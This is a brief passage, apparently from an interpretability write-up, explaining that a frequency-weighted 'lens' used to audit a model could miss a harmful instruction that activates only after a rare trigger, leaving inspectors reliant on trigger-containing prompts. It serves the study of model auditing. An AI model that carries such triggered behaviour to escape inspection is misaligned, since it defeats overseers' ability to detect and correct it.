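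The lens's bias toward consistent effects is a particular problem in an audit. As in the spider example, the lens weights each effect by how often it occurs, so it could easily miss a harmful instruction that takes effect only after a rare trigger. An inspector would probably need prompts containing the trigger to find the instruction, and the model's output on those prompts might reveal the behaviour without the lens.
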